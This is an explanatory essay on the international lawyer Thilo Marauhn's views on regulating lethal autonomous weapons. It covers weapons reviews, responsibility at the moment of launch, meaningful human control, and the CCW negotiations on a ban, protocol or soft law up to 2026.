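# Thilo Marauhn on the prospects for regulating lethal autonomous weapons

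## Arms control law and autonomous weapons before 2014

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). They could agree on a preventive ban, which would prohibit the weapons before armies deploy them widely. They could also write prohibitions or milder limits into a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. A political declaration would set out commitments that are not legally binding. Soft law, meaning non-binding principles, guidelines or codes, might still shape conduct and later treaties. Thilo Marauhn, a German professor of international law, works on arms control law and the law of armed conflict, the two bodies of law that bear on this choice.

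### Marauhn's work on unmanned weapons

Marauhn has held a chair in public, international and European law at the University of Giessen since 2001. He also heads the international law research group at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). According to PRIF's *Prof. Dr Thilo Marauhn*, he has held that post since 2016 and has also been professor of arms control law at the Asser Institute in The Hague since 2021. He joined PRIF's scientific advisory board in 2003 and became its chair in 2006, according to the University of Giessen.

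As unmanned aircraft spread quickly, the German parliament's technology assessment office wanted to know what they meant for Germany. Marauhn and five colleagues wrote a study for the office, finished in 2008 and published in 2013, and he co-wrote its chapter on arms control, export control and humanitarian law. In the joint summary of *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung von unbemannten Systemen*, Altmann, Alwardt and colleagues (2013) reported that military planners expected unmanned systems to aim and fire on their own one day. They saw many conceivable situations in which a human decision would take too long. They also expected that, for at least 20 years, machines would be unable to tell combatants from non-combatants except in very simple situations. That forecast predates the advances in machine vision of the 2010s, but its timing does not affect the underlying worry that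 armies might have reason to take people out of the decision before machines could replace their judgement.

From May 2010 to June 2012 the German Foundation for Peace Research (Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung) funded a project at Marauhn's chair whose German title translates roughly as "Containing unmanned armed systems through international law". Marauhn presented the findings at a parliamentary evening in Berlin in September 2012 and wrote them up for the foundation's *Unbemannte bewaffnete Systeme* (2013). Germany was then debating whether to buy armed drones. Marauhn thought people in the debate mixed up law, ethics and security policy, and confused existing law with the law they wanted, so his paper kept mainly to what existing law allows.

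Marauhn found that the legality of armed drones depends on how they are used. In a war between states, they are lawful in principle, and the distant operator is a lawful target. In a civil war, existing law favours the side that can put its control station in another country, where the law of that conflict hardly applies to it. Outside armed conflict, targeted killing by drone is as a rule unlawful. Marauhn found almost no treaties or customary rules on developing, making, acquiring or possessing drones. The limits in two treaties from the end of the Cold War, on conventional forces in Europe and on intermediate-range missiles, covered a few drones, but states had not negotiated a treaty about drones as such.

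Marauhn's paper is cautious about autonomy. He objected to treating the drone as merely a first step towards automated war, saw a qualitative difference between partly and fully automated systems, and wanted lawyers to assess usable systems before future ones. In a footnote, however, he wrote that a call for arms control is the natural conclusion for those who do see drones as a first step, and he described the case for it by Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and co-author of the 2008 study, as convincingly argued. Altmann's recommendations in the same volume include a general ban on armed unmanned vehicles, which Marauhn's paper does not endorse.

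Philipp Stroh, another co-author of the 2008 study, opposed a ban of that breadth. In his Giessen doctoral thesis, *Humanitär-völkerrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für den Einsatz luftgestützter unbemannter militärischer Kampfsysteme im bewaffneten Konflikt*, Stroh (2016) thanked Marauhn for the freedom to pursue the work and called a complete ban on airborne unmanned combat systems neither useful nor realistic. This view is Stroh's and should not be attributed to Marauhn. It also concerns drones in general, though Stroh was most worried by the trend towards more automation.

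### What counts as autonomous

Military lawyers often classify weapons by the human's role in the decision "loop". When a person is in the loop, the weapon fires only after someone approves the attack. When a person is on the loop, they watch the attack and can stop it. When the person is out of the loop, the weapon completes the attack alone.

The definition at the head of this section is close to the one that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. It is fairly broad, as Israel's Harpy shows. The Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area for hours and dives into a radar station when it detects the right kind of signal. People choose the area and the type of target before launch, but the aircraft's detection system determines which radar it hits and when. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon if "selecting a target" means picking the individual object,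 but if it means deciding what sort of thing may be attacked, the crew has already made the selection.

British military doctrine of 2011 used a much stricter definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which no weapon of the time could do. Academics also disagreed about the term. Singer and Neugebauer (2015), in *Dehumanisierung der Kriegführung*, reported that speakers at a conference of lawyers and other specialists in Frankfurt (Oder) used "autonomy" and its sub-categories in different senses. One panel began with the ability to act on sensor data and choose targets without human intervention, but then said that real autonomy required copying human emotion and metacognition, the capacity to reflect on one's own thinking. The speakers agreed that lawyers could not assess these weapons precisely without a common definition.

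Under a broad definition of autonomous weapons, a ban would cover weapons that armies already own, so it would no longer be purely preventive, and those armies would have something to lose. A narrow definition would make a ban easy to accept, but the ban might cover only machines that nobody has built and exclude the Harpy and its successors.

### Rules on use and rules on possession

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict fight. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military targets, and to attack only combatants and military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan and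 carry out an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, to limit harm to civilians, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be unlawful.

The rules on targeting apply to each particular attack, so the same weapon may be lawful in an empty stretch of desert and unlawful in a town. Marauhn's paper for the Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung illustrates how lawyers reason under these rules, using drones. He reported the objection that distance tempts operators to strike too soon and makes it harder to examine the target, for instance by a search or an arrest. He weighed this against the operator's safety, which allows more time to look, and the drone's ability to circle close to the target with heat cameras. He also noted the reply that operators may be overwhelmed by data, or that someone may tamper with the link. Marauhn concluded that drones could improve compliance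 with the rule of distinction if their makers dealt with such weak points. He also saw grounds for demanding that operators be able to break off an attack when the target changes late or the equipment fails, even if that means losing the drone.

That last demand applies best to autonomous weapons, though Marauhn did not apply it to them himself. It presupposes that a person or a machine detects the change. He mentioned both intervention by the operator and automated correction using artificial intelligence, without ranking them.

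Arms control law consists of the treaty rules that limit or forbid having, making, transferring or using weapons. Most of these rules apply in peacetime too, so they can restrict a weapon before anyone uses it. The chemical weapons treaties, another of Marauhn's subjects, show the difference between banning use and banning possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war, but a state could join it and still keep a stockpile. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons, however carefully they might use them, and requires states to destroy any they have.

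Before 2014, humanitarian law applied to every attack with autonomous weapons, as it does to any attack. But arms control law had no rule made for them, a gap Marauhn had also found for drones. A state could therefore build and buy autonomous weapons as long as it could point to some lawful use.

### The weapons review

The duty to review new weapons falls between the two fields. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. According to Stroh, reviewers consider unnecessary suffering, severe and lasting damage to the environment, indiscriminate effects, general and specific bans on particular weapons, and then likely developments in the law.

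Weapons reviews mostly apply standards from humanitarian law, but they take place in the defence ministry, years before any attack, at the stage where arms control usually applies. *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament* (2018) identifies this combination as the link between the two fields, and notes that the review also draws in other parts of international law. A state cannot lawfully use a weapon that fails the review in all circumstances, so it has little reason to buy it. If the weapon fails only in some circumstances, the state may still acquire it and restrict its use.

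Marauhn's own change of mind about drones shows how much room Article 36 leaves for interpretation. In the paper for the Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung, he argued that a drone is not itself a weapon, because the damage comes from the missile it carries; legally it resembles a fighter aircraft. A carrier can nonetheless count as a means of warfare, and steering it from a great distance could count as a method. The remaining question was whether drones were new. The expert opinion to which he contributed in 2008 had held that the conditions for a review were met. By 2013 he doubted it, since guided missiles had long allowed armies to strike from afar. He also took a lenient view of what the legal duty to make a determination requires. Even if a review was due, he thought the German ministries had probably already done the substance of it through discussions in the German Red Cross's committee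 on humanitarian law, of which he was a member, and through answers to questions in parliament.

Marauhn made an exception for unmanned aircraft that might one day make their own decisions to attack. He wrote that the distinction between aircraft and weapon might then no longer hold, and that the matter would need a separate and special examination. Under his test, the Harpy is already both aircraft and weapon because it carries its warhead into the target and is destroyed with it, though he did not spell this out.

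Enforcement is the weak point of Article 36 because each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, and no outside body checks them. Several military powers never joined Additional Protocol I, including the United States, although it reviews new weapons under its own policy. According to Singer and Neugebauer, participants at the Frankfurt (Oder) conference treated it as a matter of faith whether Article 36 could keep immature autonomous technology off the battlefield. Doubters pointed to states that had ignored such limits before, while others trusted states to comply. Some called for more openness about reviews. A government privately reviewing its own weapons can catch one that is obviously unlawful, but such reviews are poorly suited to settling questions on which governments disagree, such as how much human control the law requires.

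### The CCW and the ban on blinding lasers

The CCW gave states a place to settle such questions jointly. It is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the convention and rules on particular weapons in annexed protocols. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. The three original protocols, from 1980, cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. As technology changes, states can add protocols on weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects, the two grounds named in the convention's full title.

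States parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted Protocol IV in Vienna in October 1995. Military laboratories had built lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight, and Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for a ban since the late 1980s. The protocol forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary corrective lenses, and forbids their transfer to anyone. Because armies had not yet deployed these weapons widely, supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons cite the protocol as the precedent for banning a weapon before it comes into wide use.

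The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a real but narrow precedent for a preventive ban on autonomous weapons. It does not forbid states to develop, produce or store blinding lasers, so it is mostly a rule about use. It also does not cover blindness that other military lasers, such as rangefinders, cause incidentally. Blinding lasers were also an easier subject for negotiators, who could define them by the one injury they were designed to cause, and few armed forces saw much value in them. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to aircraft, ships or missiles, and armed forces want it because it is fast and works when radio links fail. The protocol shows that states can ban a weapon early when they can define it and do not much want it, but it is not evidence of whether they would ban a weapon they do want.

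Pressure to regulate autonomous weapons came first from outside governments. Altmann and colleagues from three other countries founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The following spring Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to pause their development in a report to the Human Rights Council. France then proposed that the CCW take up the subject. This moved it from a human rights body to a forum for weapons law, where decisions need the consent of every state party present.

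According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's member states instructed their chairperson in November 2013 to convene an informal meeting of experts to discuss questions about emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons, in light of the convention's aims. The mandate provided only for discussion, and no state had yet committed to negotiating a protocol.

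## 2014 to 2018: Marauhn on responsibility and meaningful human control

More than 80 governments attended the CCW's first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. On the third day Marauhn opened a session on areas of law other than humanitarian law. He spoke on the first question listed for the session in the *Provisional Agenda* (2014), which was how autonomous weapons could affect responsibility and accountability for violations of international law. Christof Heyns then spoke on human rights, and the international lawyer Nils Melzer on the right to use force.

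### Responsibility at the moment of launch

Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban, took notes. According to her *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014), Marauhn described responsibility as primarily an issue of command and control, not a technical one. He said that the decisive point for establishing it is "the launching of the attack", and that the programmer, commander or civilian supervisor would not escape humanitarian or criminal law. Wareham was hardly a neutral observer, but a statement that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) delivered in the same session describes Marauhn's main point in the same way.

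The talk dealt with state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever weapon they use, and owes reparation if they break the law, even without proof that a particular soldier meant harm. To punish an individual for a crime, a court needs proof of what the accused knew and wanted. Sweden told the meeting that the responsibility of states was beyond dispute, even when the decision to use force is spread over a programmer, an operator, a command and a machine.

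Marauhn may have been less categorical about individual responsibility than Wareham's summary suggests. In *Humanitarian arms control*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Grip cite the talk for a list of who might be held responsible: the machine, the programmer, the producer, the commander who ordered the mission, the operator in charge of oversight, and the state. They report that the choice among these remained contentious "for Germany". Marauhn spoke as an invited academic from Giessen, so attributing this view to the German government looks like a mistake. If the list does come from the talk, he held that someone would be legally responsible but considered it unsettled who that would be.

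### The accountability gap

Six days earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had noted the worry that nobody would be held responsible for crimes involving autonomous weapons, in its report (2014) on an expert meeting it held that March. Bonnie Docherty raised the same worry at Marauhn's session in Human Rights Watch's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts* (2014). She accepted that someone who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a crime could presumably be held responsible, but had "serious doubts" that anyone could be without such intent.

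Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to attack a column of tanks and it destroys a bus full of civilians. The state's responsibility depends on whether its forces broke a rule, for instance by failing to take feasible precautions, and the state cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. The commander's guilt is harder to establish. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians, which would cover a commander who knew the weapon often confused buses with tanks and launched it anyway. Neither standard covers a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon.

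David Akerson replied to Marauhn in ICRAC's second statement on legal issues (2014). He agreed that people could be held accountable for releasing a weapon, but said their decision would not be the final one, because the machine makes another later. He argued that people cannot anticipate the conditions the machine will meet or predict its behaviour, even if it works as programmed, and that software increasingly writes software. He concluded that people would gradually hand over control and responsibility to machines.

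This reply weakens Marauhn's position but does not refute it. A later decision by a machine does not cancel the human decision to launch, and a commander who launches something unpredictable among civilians has made a choice that a court can judge. But the less the commander could foresee, the less blame the commander bears. Marauhn can show that a human decision always comes first, but it does not follow that the person who made it is always guilty of something.

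Heather Roff had raised a different difficulty that morning, before Marauhn spoke. ICRAC's first statement on legal issues (2014) deals with command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders are liable for the crimes of subordinates under their effective control if they fail to prevent or punish those crimes. Roff pointed out that the doctrine covers commanders' responsibility for people, not weapons, and asked what it could mean to punish a "subordinate" weapons system. She was right that the doctrine fits such systems badly. But Marauhn does not need it, because he focuses on the launch, and whoever launches a weapon carries out the attack and can be directly liable for it.

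Australia asked the panel about command responsibility when an existing guided weapon malfunctions and misses its target. The comparison is useful because ordinary missiles also kill people through faults that nobody could foresee, and usually no one goes to prison for it. Autonomous weapons create a new gap in responsibility only to the extent that they make such cases more common or let commanders deliberately stay ignorant.

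Robin Geiss, a professor of international law at Glasgow, addressed the problem of accountability at the third CCW meeting of experts in April 2016. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Geiss (2016) conceded that models of accountability typically presuppose control or foreseeability, and that greater autonomy reduces both, but he denied that this makes an accountability gap inevitable. According to the University of Glasgow School of Law's *UN Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva* (2016), Geiss thought that regulation and the clarification of existing law could overcome the difficulties, especially for state responsibility, and that individual criminal responsibility raised greater conceptual problems. He noted that self-driving cars pose the same challenge.

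Geiss's argument supports Marauhn's conclusion about states better than his conclusion about individuals. For Geiss, avoiding a responsibility gap also depends on work that governments have yet to do. States could, for example, accept liability without fault, as they did in 1972 for damage their space objects cause on the ground. That would compensate victims without identifying who was at fault.

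Human Rights Watch (2015) then examined civil claims as a substitute for prosecution. Its report lists immunity for the military and its manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles, and also considers compensation without fault. Lawyers have still not settled the question of criminal responsibility, and Zamani (2025), in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, describes renewed attention to it. Legislatures could close much of the gap by amending criminal law, so the gap alone is not a reason to prohibit the weapons. It is a stronger reason to decide in advance what each person must know before a launch.

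### The conference in Frankfurt (Oder)

Marauhn's later chapter came out of the conference on "dehumanized" warfare that the Viadrina university in Frankfurt (Oder) hosted in February 2015. Singer and Neugebauer summarise the panels without naming the speakers. The first panel concluded that autonomy does not change the existing rules on state and individual responsibility, least of all when someone deliberately gives up control by using a weapon that can learn. In the last panel, a speaker on criminal law saw an advantage for prosecutors, because handing the decision to a machine already links a human to everything that follows. The difficulty was intent, particularly how far it extends towards recklessness.

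The last panel also discussed meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep real control over the use of force. According to the summary, the concept is unfit as a standard in debates about humanitarian law, and existing law has sufficient rules, including for situations separated in time and place. The remark may well be Marauhn's, since his chapter is the only one in the conference volume with human control in its title, and one of its sections concerns time and place. This is a guess, however, because the speaker is not named.

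The same panel also raised a more restrictive idea, that humanitarian law was written for people and can only deal with weapons whose behaviour is predictable. States could therefore prohibit autonomous systems that are too unpredictable to guarantee lawful conduct. An earlier panel had proposed something similar for systems that could teach themselves something unforeseen. These proposals suggest that one could reject human control as a legal test and still think some autonomous weapons should be illegal. The conference as a whole, however, found that no new rules were necessary at the time.

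### The chapter on meaningful human control

Marauhn's chapter, "Meaningful Human Control – and the Politics of International Law", appeared in *Dehumanization of Warfare* (2018), edited by Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, Robert Frau and Tassilo Singer. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt lists the same twelve-page work as "The Notion of Meaningful Human Control in Light of the Law of Armed Conflict" (2019). The chapter's headings show which problems Marauhn identified and what he concluded, but not how he argued from one to the next.

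The longest part of the chapter, about a third of it, covers the politics of terminology. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews. Within about a year, it was the main common ground at the Geneva meeting. Wareham lists Austria, France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom among the governments that stressed it, while the United States spoke of "appropriate" levels of human judgment.

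Governments could agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because it committed them to so little. Germany said that it might not be a legal principle but could guide governments' considerations, and the Netherlands asked how international law could recognise it. The American law professor Matthew Waxman warned that it could cast doubt on many weapons already in service. Delegations also disagreed about how to describe the weapons. The US delegation objected that weapons do not make decisions but match inputs against criteria that people have set, whereas Pakistan spoke of "a killing machine". Accepting that a weapon can "decide" goes some way towards accepting that the human is absent, while a delegation that rejects the word partly concedes that nothing new is happening.

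The circumstances of an attack can change after the launch. For example, a crew launches a circling munition like the Harpy at eight in the morning towards an area where an enemy radar stands in open fields. At noon the enemy drives the radar into a village and switches it on, and the munition dives. The radar is still a lawful target, but the crew weighed the danger to civilians when none were nearby.

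If the launch is decisive, as Marauhn said in 2014, the legal question is what the crew could have known when it launched the munition at eight, including that radars move and that there are villages in the area. A long flight over a large inhabited area is therefore harder to justify than a short one over desert. Responsibility at launch could also cover failing to keep a way to recall the munition. This reading of the talk fits what Marauhn had written about breaking off drone attacks, though he did not draw the connection himself.

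Thomas Nash, the director of Article 36, set a stricter test on the day of Marauhn's talk. In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, Nash (2014) said that humanitarian law obliges human commanders to judge the legality of individual attacks case by case. One judgement at eight o'clock may satisfy this test if the launch and everything the munition does in the next six hours count as a single attack, but the crew has to judge again at noon if each strike is a separate attack.

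Marauhn's next heading names cognition and volition "as elements of human control", with predictability and intent in brackets. In criminal law, cognition and volition are the two parts of the guilty mind, covering what a person foresaw and what the person wanted. This breaks the unfamiliar standard of human control down into things that courts already examine, and links the chapter to the 2014 talk.

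Predictability is the harder of the two. Roff had told the Geneva meeting that effective control over autonomous systems is impossible because they behave probabilistically. That goes too far, because officers need to know only the range of likely outcomes. Artillery shells also scatter at random, but officers can still say how many will land within a given distance of the target. Autonomous weapons are a problem where nobody knows the range of outcomes, for instance because the surroundings differ from those in the tests. France asked at the meeting what "predictable" means and how predictable these weapons are. The ICRC also asked how anyone could test a weapon adequately without predictability.

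The heading "Value-Based and Discretionary Decision-Making?" is phrased as a question. Proportionality is the obvious example of such a decision, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. The first panel at Frankfurt (Oder) doubted whether any artificial system would ever be able to make such decisions. Marco Sassòli, a professor at the University of Geneva, had told the 2014 meeting that machines would be better than people at evaluating both the military advantage and the risk.

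Discretion raises a separate problem, since the law permits many attacks that a decent soldier might decline to carry out. Some participants at Frankfurt (Oder) wanted to ban autonomous weapons because a machine cannot refuse an order. Others replied that the law already contains so much ethics that a machine need only obey the law. This reply seems too quick, because even when the law permits an attack, someone has to decide whether to make it, before the launch at the latest.

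The last section, less than a page long, is headed "Meeting the Challenges of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems by Contextual Application of the Law". So Marauhn's answer was to apply existing rules according to the circumstances of use. Several governments had reasoned this way in 2014. The United Kingdom could imagine lawful use where no civilians are present, under a high level of human oversight. Israel wanted to assess each system separately. It mentioned limits on territory, targets and tasks, and programming a weapon to hold back and wait for a human when the situation is unclear. A panel at Frankfurt (Oder) found few practical difficulties at sea, where military targets are usually isolated.

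Jeroen van den Boogaard and Mark Roorda, Dutch specialists in military law, hold a related view. They look for human control more in the targeting process before launch, when people choose the target, the weapon and the conditions of use, than in supervision of the weapon in flight. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's law blog, distinguishes human control from human involvement, which the debate tends to merge. If autonomous weapons would make governments more willing to go to war, for example, states might want a minimum of human involvement for that reason alone, and could require it without calling it control.

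### Replies from the supporters of human control

Article 36 accepted that human control is implicit in existing law on the use of force, but said that no rule explicitly requires it (Boillot 2014, *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*). Marauhn's approach leaves it implicit, which works as long as states interpret the law in the same way, but the Geneva meeting had just shown that they do not.

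Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini accept part of the criticism. In *Filling the Empty Box*, published by the European Society of International Law, they note that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts agreed in August 2018 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force, but that there is no consensus beyond this. Even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about its content. Amoroso and Tamburrini see this as a reason to define the concept rather than abandon it.

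Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) start from the three main objections to autonomous weapons: that they could not comply with humanitarian law, would leave an accountability gap, and offend human dignity. Each objection implies a role for the human, who must be able to prevent the machine's unlawful mistakes, be in a position to answer for the attack, and be the one who decides about a life. Someone who presses a button without information or time fills none of these roles, so the control is perfunctory.

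This is the best answer to the charge of vagueness, and it shows where the disagreement with Marauhn lies. His approach can accommodate the first two tasks, since a commander who plans carefully and restricts the weapon well may prevent most mistakes and will certainly be answerable. But it cannot accommodate the third if it is wrong in itself for a machine to select the person it kills, because no amount of care before the launch would make that right. Humanitarian law has no clear rule on this, and applying the law in context will not produce one.

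Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, analyse how human rights law intersects with humanitarian law in the case of autonomous weapons, and ask how far their argument extends to other military uses of AI. Right after Marauhn's talk, Heyns had likewise reminded delegates that human rights law applies at all times. Including human rights law widens the "existing law" that lawyers would have to apply in context. Marauhn's own heading does not exclude it, but the title in the Frankfurt institute's list mentions only the law of armed conflict.

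Other writers doubt that people can keep meaningful control at all. A post on the ICRC's blog (2018) argues that digital systems shape how their users think about ethics and the use of force, so the technology may already have influenced the reasoning of the human in the loop. If this is right, it weakens Marauhn's position as much as his opponents', because the commander who plans the launch relies on the same kind of system.

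### Consequences for new treaty law

If the launch is decisive and existing law applies in context, a treaty that merely demands "meaningful human control" would add little, because it would give states a new phrase to interpret in place of the old rules. More useful rules would limit how long a weapon may search, over what area and for which targets, and would set how well its users must understand its behaviour. These are inferences from the talk and the chapter's headings. Marauhn did not propose them there.

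Marauhn's approach does not rule out a ban. He was discussing who is responsible for an attack and when an attack is lawful, whereas arms control addresses whether states should possess a weapon at all. States have outlawed weapons that a careful commander could have used lawfully. An arms race or a lower threshold for war would be a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons even if a commander accepted responsibility for every launch.

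The approach also leaves open who decides when states apply the same rule to the same weapon and reach different results. Each government initially judges its own launches, just as it reviews its own weapons. Courts may correct that judgment years later, if a case reaches them and the evidence of what the commander knew still exists.

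## A ban, a protocol, a declaration or soft law, and how each could be verified

### The campaign for a preventive ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London in April 2013, demanding a treaty against developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. States that joined the treaty would have had to give up such weapons entirely, even for attacks that existing law allows. The practical argument for acting early is that armies lose something when they give up a weapon they have already bought and planned around. The ICRC (2026) still makes this argument, and expects the risks to be "far harder to contain" after wide deployment.

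By 2020 Human Rights Watch had counted 30 governments in favour of a ban, including China, which wanted to prohibit only the use of the weapons and not their development. The United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom were not among them. The most serious objection to a ban that these four reject is that it would bind mainly states that were not going to build the weapons anyway. Taken literally, a ban would also cover the guns that warships use to shoot down missiles approaching too fast for any sailor to react. Few campaigners wanted to outlaw those guns, but every exemption makes it harder to define what the ban covers.

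The campaign's demands have become more specific. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the coalition now calls itself, wants binding rules on meaningful human control and a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. By 2026 the treaty proposals in Geneva would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest.

### The guiding principles of 2019

Soft law came next because it was the only option everyone could agree on. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts settled on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. CCW member states endorsed the list that November. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. States should review new weapons, assess the risks, and guard against hacking and theft by terrorists. They should also avoid describing the technology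 as if it were human.

Russia, the United States, China and Israel all accepted the list of principles, which required little of them. Most of the principles are either duties that states already had or requests to consider something, so an outsider could check hardly anything. A government could publish how it reviews its weapons, but it is not required to.

The list influenced later drafting. Its principle that accountability cannot be transferred to machines reappears almost word for word in the Group's draft of December 2025. In September 2026 the Group adopted a much longer set of elements by consensus, and these too are soft law until states turn them into a treaty. The Group's mandate left open what kind of instrument the elements might lead to. According to a machine transcript from the United Nations, the Turkish delegate said that references to control and human judgment "do not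 establish new legal standards", and that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

### The political declaration of 2023

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that November. It covers all military AI, from logistics software to weapons. States that endorse it commit to legal reviews, testing and training, to having senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and to being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans no weapon, and it allows a machine to select a target without anyone approving the strike. The February version also committed states to keeping humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that commitment in November.

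By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan. Austria also endorsed it but continued to press for a treaty. Russia, China and India did not endorse it. The declaration is more concrete than the 2019 principles about what a defence ministry should do, and its sponsor did not need anyone's consent to publish it.

But a government can drop such a commitment as easily as it made it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by late September, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua report on a *Washington Post* investigation. The investigation also found that American and Russian diplomats had just got several safeguards deleted from the Group's text in Geneva. One required humans to review targets identified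 by AI, as IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports. Some of the deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's own directive, so Washington was unwilling to accept, even in a non-binding international text, rules like those it had set for its own forces.

Marauhn gives declarations a more promising role in his general work on arms control. In the abstract of *Dispute resolution, compliance control and enforcement of international arms control law* (2007), he describes arms control as a process in which states often begin with political declarations of intent and agree on the treaty later. His first book (1994) is about one such case, Germany's renunciation of chemical weapons. In 1954 Chancellor Adenauer declared that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The allies attached the declaration to a treaty and set up an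 agency to check compliance.

Marauhn did not apply this sequence to autonomous weapons, but if one does, the 2023 American declaration looks like a poor first step. Adenauer's declaration was part of a bargain that let West Germany rearm and join NATO, so there was a treaty ready to include it. There was no such treaty for the American declaration, and three years later the United States was resisting one.

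### A protocol with two tiers

In 2021 ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, argued for a different design, a CCW protocol that would prohibit particular kinds of autonomous weapon. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), they wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, weapons aimed at people, and weapons that are too unpredictable or that nobody can adequately oversee or explain. The ICRC proposed in the same year to prohibit unpredictable and anti-personnel systems and to regulate all others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Article 36 (2025) found a "two-tier structure of positive obligation and prohibition" in the Group's draft as well.

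That draft, the Group's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what a protocol might contain. The version of 18 December 2025 defines autonomous weapons broadly, including a weapon even if people set its target parameters beforehand, so the definition covers the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone.

The prohibitions cover weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and any use whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. States would also refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures. All other autonomous weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its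 mission without a human, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it disables itself.

A Harpy crew would therefore have to decide before launch how long the munition may circle and over what area. Such limits fit Marauhn's view that the launch is the decisive moment, since they govern what a commander decides then. However, he has not endorsed the draft, and the connection is an inference.

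The draft's main prohibition is circular, because a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already unlawful to use. A version from November 2024 went further and prohibited using systems that operate without human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. By December 2025, the draft said instead that human control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack human control.

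The ICRC proposed two additions in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk striking civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a bus can be a lawful target in the morning, when it carries soldiers, and may be full of commuters by the afternoon.

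These two additions would change what armies may do more than the rest of the draft would. They are also easier to apply than a general demand for control, because they refer to the kind of target. They would allow a Harpy but not a drone that hunts for people carrying rifles. A sceptic would reply that a lawful combatant is a legitimate target, and that a machine might one day recognise a surrender better than a frightened soldier. Russia makes a broader version of this argument. In the United Nations' transcript of preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate says these weapons could greatly help compliance with humanitarian law, sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and wants each state to decide its own forms of human control.

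The text that the Group adopted in September 2026 was weaker than the drafts. At the same meeting, Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute, but it still wanted to negotiate a protocol based on what remained. Human Rights Watch also considered the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiations, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

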